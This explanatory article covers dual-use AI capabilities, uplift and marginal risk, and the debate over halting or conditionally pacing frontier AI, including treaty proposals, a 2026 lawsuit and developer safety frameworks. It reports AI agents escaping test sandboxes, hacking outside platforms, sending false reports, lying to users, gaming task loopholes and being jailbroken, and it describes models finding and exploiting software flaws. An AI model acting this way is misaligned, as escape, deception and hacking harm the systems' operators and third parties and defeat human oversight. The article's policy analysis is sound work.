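# Dual-Use Capabilities of Existing AI Models and the Case for Limiting Further Growth

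## Dual use, uplift and the kinds of capability limit

A dual-use capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is an ability that can be used for both good and harm, so removing it to prevent the harm also removes the benefit. Current general-purpose models have several. A model that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who fix programs and thieves who break into them, and a model that advises on laboratory work may speed up vaccine development or help someone develop a weapon. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at the time. Developers keep releasing stronger ones, and their capacity for benefit and harm tends to grow together.

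People disagree about what should follow from this. Some want to halt the growth of capabilities at about the present level. Others would let growth continue only when developers can show that their protections are sufficient, and a third group would let it continue while concentrating on stronger defences. All three groups use the words "uplift", "risk" and "limit", often in different senses, so these terms need to be defined before the arguments are considered.

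### One ability, two uses

Software security is the plainest example. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program's code that an outsider can exploit, and anyone who wants to repair or exploit it has to find it first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026), describes how a model searches for one. They gave Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asked it to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, proposed places where a flaw might lie, and ran the program to check. It then either concluded that there was no bug or wrote a report with a sample exploit and the steps to reproduce it. One such report concerned a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker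 crash machines over the network. The maintainer needs that report to fix the mistake, but an attacker could use the same report to exploit it.

A security patch can also help attackers, because it reveals a flaw that remains in every machine that has not yet installed the patch. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) described tests in which Mythos Preview turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into working exploits in hours instead of weeks.

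Export-control law uses "dual use" in an older and narrower sense, for goods and software with both civilian and military purposes. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a brief from a European think tank, takes this definition from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement that 42 countries recognise. Those rules exempt software that is generally available to the public, so it is unclear how they would treat a chatbot that anyone can use. US rules on pathogen research already use a broader sense, which covers work that might affect public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The broader sense fits AI better because the line between civilian and military use doesn't separate harmful uses from protective ones. Ransomware gangs can misuse AI with no military involvement, and a security team that looks for flaws may well work for an army.

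*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's database by mistake, nobody wanted that result, and a more reliable assistant would be better for everyone. Greater reliability does not solve the problem of dual use in the same way, because it also makes AI more useful to people who intend harm.

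Technology made only to do harm is at the other extreme. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from pictures of people. Society loses almost nothing by banning it, so there is no trade-off to weigh. The same is true of software whose only function is to guide a warhead.

Official definitions do not always keep to these distinctions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), exclude accidents but take their central term from a 2023 executive order, since revoked. That order called a model "dual-use" if it performed well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. Its examples were help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The definition does not mention benefits,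 and evading human control is closer to a malfunction than to a user's bad intent.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the best tools they would otherwise have. If p₀ is the chance without the model and p₁ the chance with it, uplift is p₁ − p₀. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 10 in 100 novices can finish a laboratory procedure with a search engine and textbooks, and 25 in 100 can finish it with a new model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If 22 in 100 could already finish it with last year's model, which is still on sale, the new model's uplift over that model is 3 points. Both figures are correct, but the first measures what AI has added so far, while the second comes closer to measuring what one more step of growth would add.

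Carlini and colleagues give an example of what large uplift might look like. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Anthropic also states that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws have dropped dramatically. These are anecdotes and a developer's own judgement, with no comparison group. Estimating p₁ − p₀ requires something like a controlled trial.

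Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any rise in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI institute reserves the term for what bad actors could do in the real world. Anthropic uses it mainly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, without a methodological definition. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, so its uplift figures are not comparable with RAND's.

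Whereas uplift concerns one person and one task, marginal risk is the harm that a model adds to society beyond what would have happened without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) gave an early description of the idea and a procedure for applying it. An analyst first establishes how much of the harm already exists without the models under study, then which defences already work against it, and finally what the models add. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guidelines likewise apply only to a model's "additional or novel misuse risk".

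A model can give large uplift and still add little marginal risk. As the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, public harms often require a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. If an attack requires both a design and a physical step, and the attacker has a 1% chance of managing the physical step, the attack succeeds at most 1% of the time, however good the model's help with the design. Conversely, a modest uplift can add substantial risk if it reaches very many people, some of whom would not otherwise have tried.

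Comparing each model only with the one before can hide how much risk has accumulated. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase overall. If ten releases each add one unit of harm, each looks harmless by itself, but the total is ten units. Someone deciding on a single release can reasonably consider only the unit it adds. A halt stops the whole series, so anyone arguing for or against it has to count all ten.

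### What counts as a limit

Strictly speaking, a capability limit is a rule against training or using models above a stated level of capability, either temporarily or permanently. In ordinary debate, people also use "limit" for measures that set no maximum level but change what a particular model can do or who may use it.

| Measure | What it does | Does it stop growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent cap | Sets a highest level, at or above today's, with no end date | Yes, once models reach the level |
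| Halt | Holds all frontier developers at about the present level | Yes, at once |
| Temporary pause | Stops further training or use of stronger models until a set date | Yes, until that date |
| Delay tied to safeguards | Holds back the next step until protections are in place | Only while the condition remains unmet |
| Removal of one narrow ability | Produces a model without a particular skill or body of knowledge | No |
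| Restriction of access | Decides who may use a model and for what | No |

A pause and a delay tied to safeguards are both temporary, but a pause ends on a set date, whether or not anyone has used the time, while the delay ends when a developer has put adequate safeguards in place. A safeguard is any measure that reduces harm from a model without making the model less capable, such as misuse filters or monitoring. Such a delay usually works through a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a stop. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends thresholds of this kind for harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse. It also recommends that operators keep the means to reduce a system's functions, roll it back or shut it down. Unlike a stop on training, these measures can be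 applied to models already in use.

Developers usually start removing a narrow ability by filtering the training data. OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the data for its image generator DALL-E 2 to make the model worse at producing them. Bengio and colleagues report that this kind of filtering can resist later attempts to retrain a model for harm ten times better than defences added after training, though it may also damage useful abilities. How well filtering works depends on whether the harmful skill comes from material that can be separated from the rest of the data. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview to break into software. According to Carlini and colleagues, that skill emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which a developer could not remove and still sell the model for programming.

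Access restrictions range from filters on particular requests to checks on customers' identities. One form is staged access, in which a developer gives a model's riskier abilities first, or only, to vetted users such as software defenders. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected industry partners and open-source developers. Staged access works only if the model stays on the developer's own computers, which rules out open-weight models. Their trained parameters are public, so anyone can run and change them and nobody can recall them.

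Terms for limiting capabilities are loose and can cover very different measures. In Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, "capabilities interventions" include output filters, withholding a model's parameters, export controls on chips and deciding not to build a system at all. Anderljung and Hazell consider such measures most warranted when misuse would do great harm, when other remedies work poorly alone, and when the restriction can be well targeted. Their argument supports restricting some capabilities in some circumstances rather than a general halt, although they allow that it may become wise not to develop certain kinds of dual-use system.

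### Existing power and added harm

A halt to further growth can change only the harm and benefit that growth would add. It leaves existing models in place, so attackers and defenders both keep the tools they have. The fact that today's models can break into computers therefore doesn't by itself justify a halt. Harm from these models is a reason not to release them in the first place, and perhaps to withdraw some of them, but it occurs whether or not anyone trains a stronger one.

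A halt would not hold the harm exactly at today's level, because users would keep learning how to get more out of existing models. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have reportedly drawn greater cyber abilities from some models than pre-release tests had found, by building additional software around them.

The capabilities of existing models are still evidence of how much a stronger model would add. When Anthropic's researchers had an earlier model, Opus 4.6, write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. A jump that large between two models is a reason to expect that the next one could add something too. But if present models already give attackers nearly everything they need for some task, a stronger model would have less to add to that task.

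### The decision as an inequality

Let "added harm" stand for the harm that further growth would cause over and above the harm from existing models. If nobody halts, all of it arrives. If the developers inside the limit halt, a share λ (lambda) of it arrives anyway from developers outside the limit, who may be in other countries or in hiding. The halt prevents the rest, and it pays if

(1 − λ) × added harm > benefits lost + cost of enforcement

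In an example with invented units, the added harm is 10, a halt would lose 5 in benefits, and enforcement would take another 0.5. The halt is worthwhile only if λ, the share of the harm that outsiders would still supply, is below 0.45. At 0.4 the halt prevents 6 units of harm, which is more than the 5.5 lost, but at 0.5 it prevents only 5. Two people could therefore agree about every danger and benefit of AI and still disagree about a halt, because one thinks outsiders would supply 40% of the harm and the other thinks 50%.

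The example simplifies by holding the lost benefits at 5 in both cases. Outside developers would supply useful models as well as dangerous ones, so a higher λ should reduce the lost benefits too. If they shrank in proportion, to about 4.2, the halt would still be worthwhile at λ = 0.5, with gains of 5 against losses of roughly 4.7. The case for a halt therefore depends a good deal on whether the outside developers' customers are mostly criminals or mostly legitimate users such as hospitals.

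The harm in the formula is an expected value, the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A small chance of an enormous catastrophe can therefore make up most of the total, and much of the dispute about the "10" concerns that one unlikely event.

Anderljung and Hazell weigh restrictions with a related test, the product of two ratios. The first divides the harm from misuse by the value of legitimate use. The second measures how much more the restriction reduces misuse than legitimate use. A good filter scores well on the second ratio because it blocks criminals more often than researchers. A halt scores worse because it withholds the stronger model from both, and worse still if outsiders then supply the criminals. With the invented units, the product is 10/5 × 0.6 = 1.2 when λ is 0.4, and exactly 1 when λ is 0.5, before enforcement costs.

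The inequality can show only that a halt is better than unrestricted growth, which may not be the best alternative. At λ = 0.4, the halt's net gain is 0.5 units. If a vetted-access scheme prevented 3 units of harm, half as much as the halt, but lost 1 unit of benefits and had running costs of 0.5, its net gain would be 1.5 units and it would be the better choice.

Added harm can also be negative. Whether it is depends on the offence-defence balance, that is, on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have adapted. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the end, and they argue from the history of fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random inputs until something breaks. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but today they are a standard means of protecting important open-source code. If stronger models changed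 total harm by −2 units, a halt at λ = 0.4 would forgo 1.2 units of protection and cost another 5.5 besides, and no value of λ could rescue it. (The same protection must not then appear a second time among the benefits lost.)

The analogy comes from a company that sells the models, and the same researchers concede that attackers may gain in the short term if laboratories release models carelessly. Another reason for doubt, from Bengio and colleagues, is that defenders in critical sectors need tools of proven reliability, for which no standard quality checks exist, while attackers can use whatever works. Software also favours defence, because a maintainer can fix a flaw permanently and send the fix to everyone. The human immune system can't be fixed this way, so even a negative figure for software wouldn't show that the figure for biology is negative too.

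## The case for halting capability growth

People who want a halt believe that further capability growth would do more harm than good. Four documents make the case: a public statement, an essay, a draft treaty and a lawsuit. They propose rather different limits, and most are based more on the risk of AI that nobody can control than on the risk of criminals using AI.

### What the proposals ask for

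The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The institute has counted almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in *Asia Times* that this is a global ban, unlike the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023.

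Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the same institute, wants a lower limit on capability. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023), an essay he last revised in March 2025, he proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose. Governments would hold AI's general capability at about human level and allow more only with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue.

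The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has the most detailed plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban research that makes general models more capable, and would allow large clusters of AI chips (more than about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) only in monitored facilities. Existing models would stay in use, but new ones would be limited to about a quarter of the training operations used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴.

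The fourth proposal is before a court. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Nagle, in *Just the Docs*, they want an immediate injunction barring each company from building or deploying any system more capable than its most advanced current model. They also want the court to stop AI systems from directing AI research on their own.

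| Proposal | Highest level allowed | Whom it binds | When the limit ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Anything short of superintelligence | Everyone | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Keep the Future Human | About human level in general ability | Everyone, through governments | After strong safety guarantees and a global dialogue |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs of 10²⁴ operations | All countries, if possible | When methods of control have a record of success, perhaps after decades |
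| California lawsuit | The defendants' best current models | Five American developers | When the companies prove that humans control the technology |

Only the treaty and the lawsuit would set a limit at about the present level. A model could become much better at breaking into computers, or at advising on pathogens, and still fall far short of superintelligence. The Statement therefore does little for someone who mainly fears criminals using the next model. Aguirre's limit might also allow a system that matches a human expert in virology.

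All four limits could end, so they look like the safeguard-based delays that some developers have adopted for themselves. But ending these limits would require satisfying scientists at large, governments or a judge, rather than the company that wants to release the model.

The plaintiffs in the lawsuit are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, a statute against unlawful and unfair business practices, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog's account of the complaint, lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

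- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

As of 13 November 2026 no court had ruled on these allegations and no defendant had filed a response.

State governments have asked for less than an outright halt to capability growth. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a motion that was still pending in November. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. California's attorney general sued OpenAI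 on 16 November, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the company to change its business practices and surrender profits.

### The premises and who asserts them

The dual-use case for a halt has five premises: current models already give serious help with destructive acts, the next ones will give more, safeguards lag behind, existing and specialised systems can supply much of the benefit, and a coordinated halt is possible. No single document argues for all five equally strongly.

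The plaintiffs make the strongest claim about current models. In their press release, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, they allege that existing systems have already "empowered terrorists and other bad actors". But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents in which, by the plaintiffs' own account, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acted without human control. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into an outside platform. Other agents allegedly got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents provide little evidence of how much a model helps a human criminal. Scher and colleagues'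 case does not depend on the claim that current models are already dangerous, since they describe current applications as safe and want people to keep them.

There is much more agreement that stronger models will bring more danger. The plaintiffs write that today's systems are "the least capable they will ever be". Scher and colleagues argue for stopping early because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be before a dangerous ability appears. If governments wait until a dangerous model exists, they will have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. This is a good argument against planning to stop at the last moment, but it doesn't establish how much harm the next model would add.

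The plaintiffs argue that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm and do not fully understand the systems they build. Scher and colleagues point out that in 2025 users could still fairly easily word requests to get answers that developers had tried to block. Models also exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users, despite training meant to prevent this. If developers can't solve these problems, the argument goes, they are unlikely to control a superintelligence, which would be much harder. This inference is reasonable for control but weaker for misuse, because a developer can check its customers' identities or withhold a model even when the model's refusals are unreliable.

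The plaintiffs also quote the companies' executives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These remarks are awkward for the defendants, and executives who hope to sell AI have little to gain by exaggerating its dangers to a court. But the remarks are imprecise evidence for a halt, since Amodei's estimate covers the technology's whole future and he did not say how much lower the risk would be if development stopped at today's models.

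Aguirre gives the fullest defence of the premise about benefits. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that a limit would not throw away the promise of AI, because people could keep building many other forms of it. He expects these to help in medicine, research and consumer products. The Statement likewise says that AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. Scher and colleagues would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars from their research ban, but admit that their treaty would give up some beneficial capabilities. How many it would give up depends on whether the hardest problems in medicine and science need stronger general models.

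The remaining issue is coordination. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the limit elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. Aguirre thinks limits would need less international cooperation than people suppose.

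The six-month estimate is a serious problem for the lawsuit, which would bind only American companies. In UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*, Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, argues that a pause need not weaken the United States against China if Washington negotiates an agreement with Beijing. He also wants government inspections and the power to stop forbidden work. A California court cannot order the negotiations or China's consent, so the injunction would be at most a first step.

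American companies may not be free to stop together. In September 2026 a group of subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers accept that each company may slow down by itself, but argue that antitrust law forbids rivals to do so jointly. All four developers also face another suit for not stopping. An injunction or a statute would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies would be obeying an order and would not need an agreement with one another.

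The misuse case for a halt requires most of these premises to be true at once. Someone who gave each of the five an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all five are true at only 33%. Scher and colleagues answer this kind of doubt by arguing that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear power station. This is a strong reply, but it depends on the risk of extinction, and fears of extinction are mostly about losing control of AI rather than about misuse.

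### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. Loss of control means that the system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, usually because training has given it goals they did not intend, a problem researchers call misalignment. Campaigners often mention the two dangers together, although they require different remedies.

Scher and colleagues list cyberattacks and new biological weapons among the dangers of advanced AI, but add that "humanity can probably survive them". The halt they propose is "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", with protection against misuse as an added benefit. Aguirre's main concern is similar, since he wants AI to remain a tool and not become "a new species" that supplants us. The Statement's supporters have more concerns, including lost freedoms and national security, but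 the ban they call for applies only to superintelligence and would end only when scientists agree that people can control it.

The lawsuit raises concerns about both misuse and control. The plaintiffs warn that the companies' models will spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, but three of the five practices they challenge (self-improvement, escape and hacking by AI agents) concern control. Meeting their demand that AI stop directing AI research would do little to prevent criminals from getting help from chatbots.

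The two grounds for a halt, misuse and loss of control, differ in when the danger starts. A criminal can't misuse a model until it is released, leaked or stolen, but a system that escapes its developers can do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke out of a test. Restricting access to vetted users therefore helps against misuse but does almost nothing about loss of control, while a limit on training addresses both.

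They also differ in scale. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, before counting future generations. A hypothetical case of misuse, a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills 10 million people, amounts to one million. That is still terrible, but stronger models could plausibly save a million lives through better medicine, so the benefits lost by halting become a serious consideration again.

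The case for a partial halt is weaker for loss of control than for misuse, though. Stopping most developers may prevent a good part of the harm from misuse, because fewer criminals will find a capable model that will help them. But one developer outside the limit is enough to cause a takeover, so the share of harm that outsiders would still cause, λ in the inequality for a halt, could be close to 1 even if nearly everyone complied. Scher and colleagues accept this, which is why they want enforcement in every country and are prepared to restrict research. An incomplete halt could still give researchers more time, but that would help only if they used it to solve the problem of control.

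If misuse were the only reason for a halt, the 10% figure would no longer apply, and neither would the objection to training a stronger model in the first place. A developer could train one, test it, give software defenders access until they had fixed the worst flaws, and then sell it. There would still be a good case for delaying release, vetting users and keeping some models from becoming open-weight. A full halt would be justified only if a model could have an ability so destructive that defenders could never catch up, and if there were reason to think that developers could not keep it from people who would use it.

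### The vulnerable world argument

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is about technology in general, makes the best-known argument that such an ability may be coming. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial discoveries, grey balls are mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because nobody knows how to make the world forget a discovery.

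Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and he thinks this has been partly luck. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large industrial plants, but physicists could not have known this before they did the research. He asks the reader to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion at home from materials such as glass, metal and a battery, which governments could hardly have banned.

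Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but the more people are able to, the more likely it is that at least one of them wants to. If one person in a million has the wish and a million people have the means, the chance that at least one person has both is about 63%. If five million people have the means, it is over 99%. Stronger AI could increase this risk even if it invented nothing, by giving more people the skill to use a weapon that experts already know how to make.

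The last step in the argument is that the risk accumulates with repeated discovery. If every major discovery had an independent 1% chance of being a black ball, the chance of having drawn at least one would be 63% after 100 discoveries and 95% after 300, and continued discovery would eventually produce one. Bostrom holds that devastation is then likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably prevent crimes before they happen, no global authority can solve the hardest problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary widely. He leaves open whether this hypothesis is true, but holds that nobody should be confident that it is false.

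Whether continued drawing eventually produces a black ball depends on what is in the urn. The urn may contain no black balls of this kind, or they may become rarer as defences improve. If the chance of drawing one started at 1% and halved with every draw, the total chance over all future draws would never exceed 2%.

The argument also does not lead directly to a halt to AI, because human scientists would keep making discoveries with the help of existing models. In the 1% example, the risk reaches one half after 69 discoveries. If stronger AI raised the pace from 10 major discoveries a year to 20, that point would come after about three and a half years instead of seven. A halt would gain only those extra three and a half years, so its value depends on what people do with them.

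The main objection is that Bostrom's argument supports surveillance or better defences just as well as a halt. Bostrom would agree with much of this. He considers restricting technology as one possible remedy, but thinks a general stop to invention is neither realistic nor desirable. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, and he gives more attention to policing and global governance. His most notorious example is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, so that the authorities can step in before anyone uses a black ball.

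Scher and colleagues respond to the argument about defence by saying that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers permanently. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in software, models will probably be able to attack important systems for a time before anyone repairs them. The point about timing is sound, but it supports a delay only until the repairs are done. To justify a longer halt, they need attackers to have a permanent advantage, which they present only as a possibility, with little evidence that stronger AI would cause it.

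Once a weapon needs only household materials, the police have to watch every household. Halting AI capability growth before then would need far less intrusion than Bostrom's panopticon. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors can watch data centres and leave most people alone.

This advantage shrinks as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of 10²² operations would match one of 10²⁴ today, and their treaty requires no monitoring below 10²². They would therefore also restrict research, which means monitoring the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skill to do it. They concede that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence might otherwise give one to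 ten people unrivalled power. That may persuade readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who worry only about criminals using a somewhat better model would be accepting the surveillance of scientists to prevent a much smaller harm.

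## The case for advancing only when safeguards are shown to suffice

A less drastic limit would let developers keep training stronger models, but only take each step once they can show that their safeguards are good enough. A company would be delayed for as long as it took to build adequate protections, and would have to stop if it never managed to. People who hold this view agree with the advocates of a halt that stronger models will be more dangerous in the wrong hands, but they don't think the danger is fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, and rejects the idea that building AI carries a set chance of disaster, like a throw of dice.

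### From threshold to delay

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, calls the promises behind this view "if-then commitments". If a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place or hold the model back. So the developer sets a threshold in advance, tests each new model against it, and checks whether its safeguards provide the protections required at that threshold.

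OpenAI's version is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which has two levels for cybersecurity. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or if it automates the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find and write working zero-day exploits (which use flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about and so haven't patched) of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a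 High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

Anthropic's two levels for chemical and biological weapons depend on how much a model helps people. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the people helped may be a team with expert support. For both levels, Anthropic has to estimate what a person could do with the model. OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do alone, which is easier to test because nobody has to recruit novices or build a weapon.

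All these definitions leave room for judgement. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many", or how well defended a "hardened" system must be. A model that needed one hint from a human in every attack would not meet the first part of the Critical definition, even though a criminal could easily supply the hint.

Developers have dealt with some of this vagueness by acting before they are sure. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger protections on its model Claude Opus 4 after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts. OpenAI took the same approach to biology that year. When the burden is on developers to show that a model is safe, a mistaken test more often leads to needless precautions than to a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

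Deciding when safeguards suffice is harder, because the thresholds indicate how dangerous a model is but not how much of that danger is acceptable once safeguards are in place. If a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and criminals make 1,000 attempts, ten succeed. A company might reasonably accept that in return for the model's benefits if each success yields a working piece of ransomware, but ten are far too many if one could start a pandemic.

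Karnofsky admits that such commitments are often vague and poorly justified. He defends them as early versions that companies can improve with use, as they do their products, because proper research on the risks could take decades to mature. He would judge them by whether companies revise them often and resolve the open questions. This defence was fair in 2024, when developers had little experience of dangerous models. In 2026 developers had several opportunities to show whether they would keep their commitments.

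### Astra and its successor

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical cyber level. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then paused all work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the model's weights (the trained parameters that a thief would need to run it). OpenAI also added monitors to detect risky actions and promised that government agencies and independent safety organisations would test Astra's cyber abilities before deployment.

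The slowdown soon extended beyond Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two separate reasons for concern: Astra's possible Critical rating, and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) that prepares its latest models for release.

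On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In the same announcement, it said that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release (Financial Express, *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*). It began releasing the model two days later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that the broad release would leave out the strongest cyber functions, which only a small group of testers would receive.

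This sequence followed the framework fairly closely. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, tightened its security, and withheld the abilities that had caused the alarm. But it released the model less than four weeks after the first warning, and it had written the threshold, rated the model and approved the safeguards itself. In August, before the rating was settled, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that the company was working to make Astra generally available. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) gives his reason, that it is not "a good strategy to keep powerful models to a chosen few". A company that has already decided to release a model has a strong reason to find its safeguards adequate, though none of this proves that OpenAI's were not.

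OpenAI halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour by the model, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Earlier that month, an agent had escaped from a sandbox, the closed environment in which OpenAI was training it, and the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models.

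The Preparedness Framework's cyber levels could not have revealed this problem, because they rate what a model can do. Two equally skilled models would get the same rating even if only one of them ignored its instructions. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports a similar concession from Altman, who argued that the older frameworks concentrated on releasing finished models and gave too little attention to developing them safely. OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any reinforcement learning that it expects to make a frontier model much more capable.

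### Anthropic's decisions of 30 November

Amodei announced several delays at once, and some reports confused them. The six-week delay concerns a model that Anthropic has yet to train, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied it to the public release of the company's latest model.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next generation of models, the first and longest stage of their training, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. The company wants to use the time to better protect its models' weights and improve their alignment with what people intend. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

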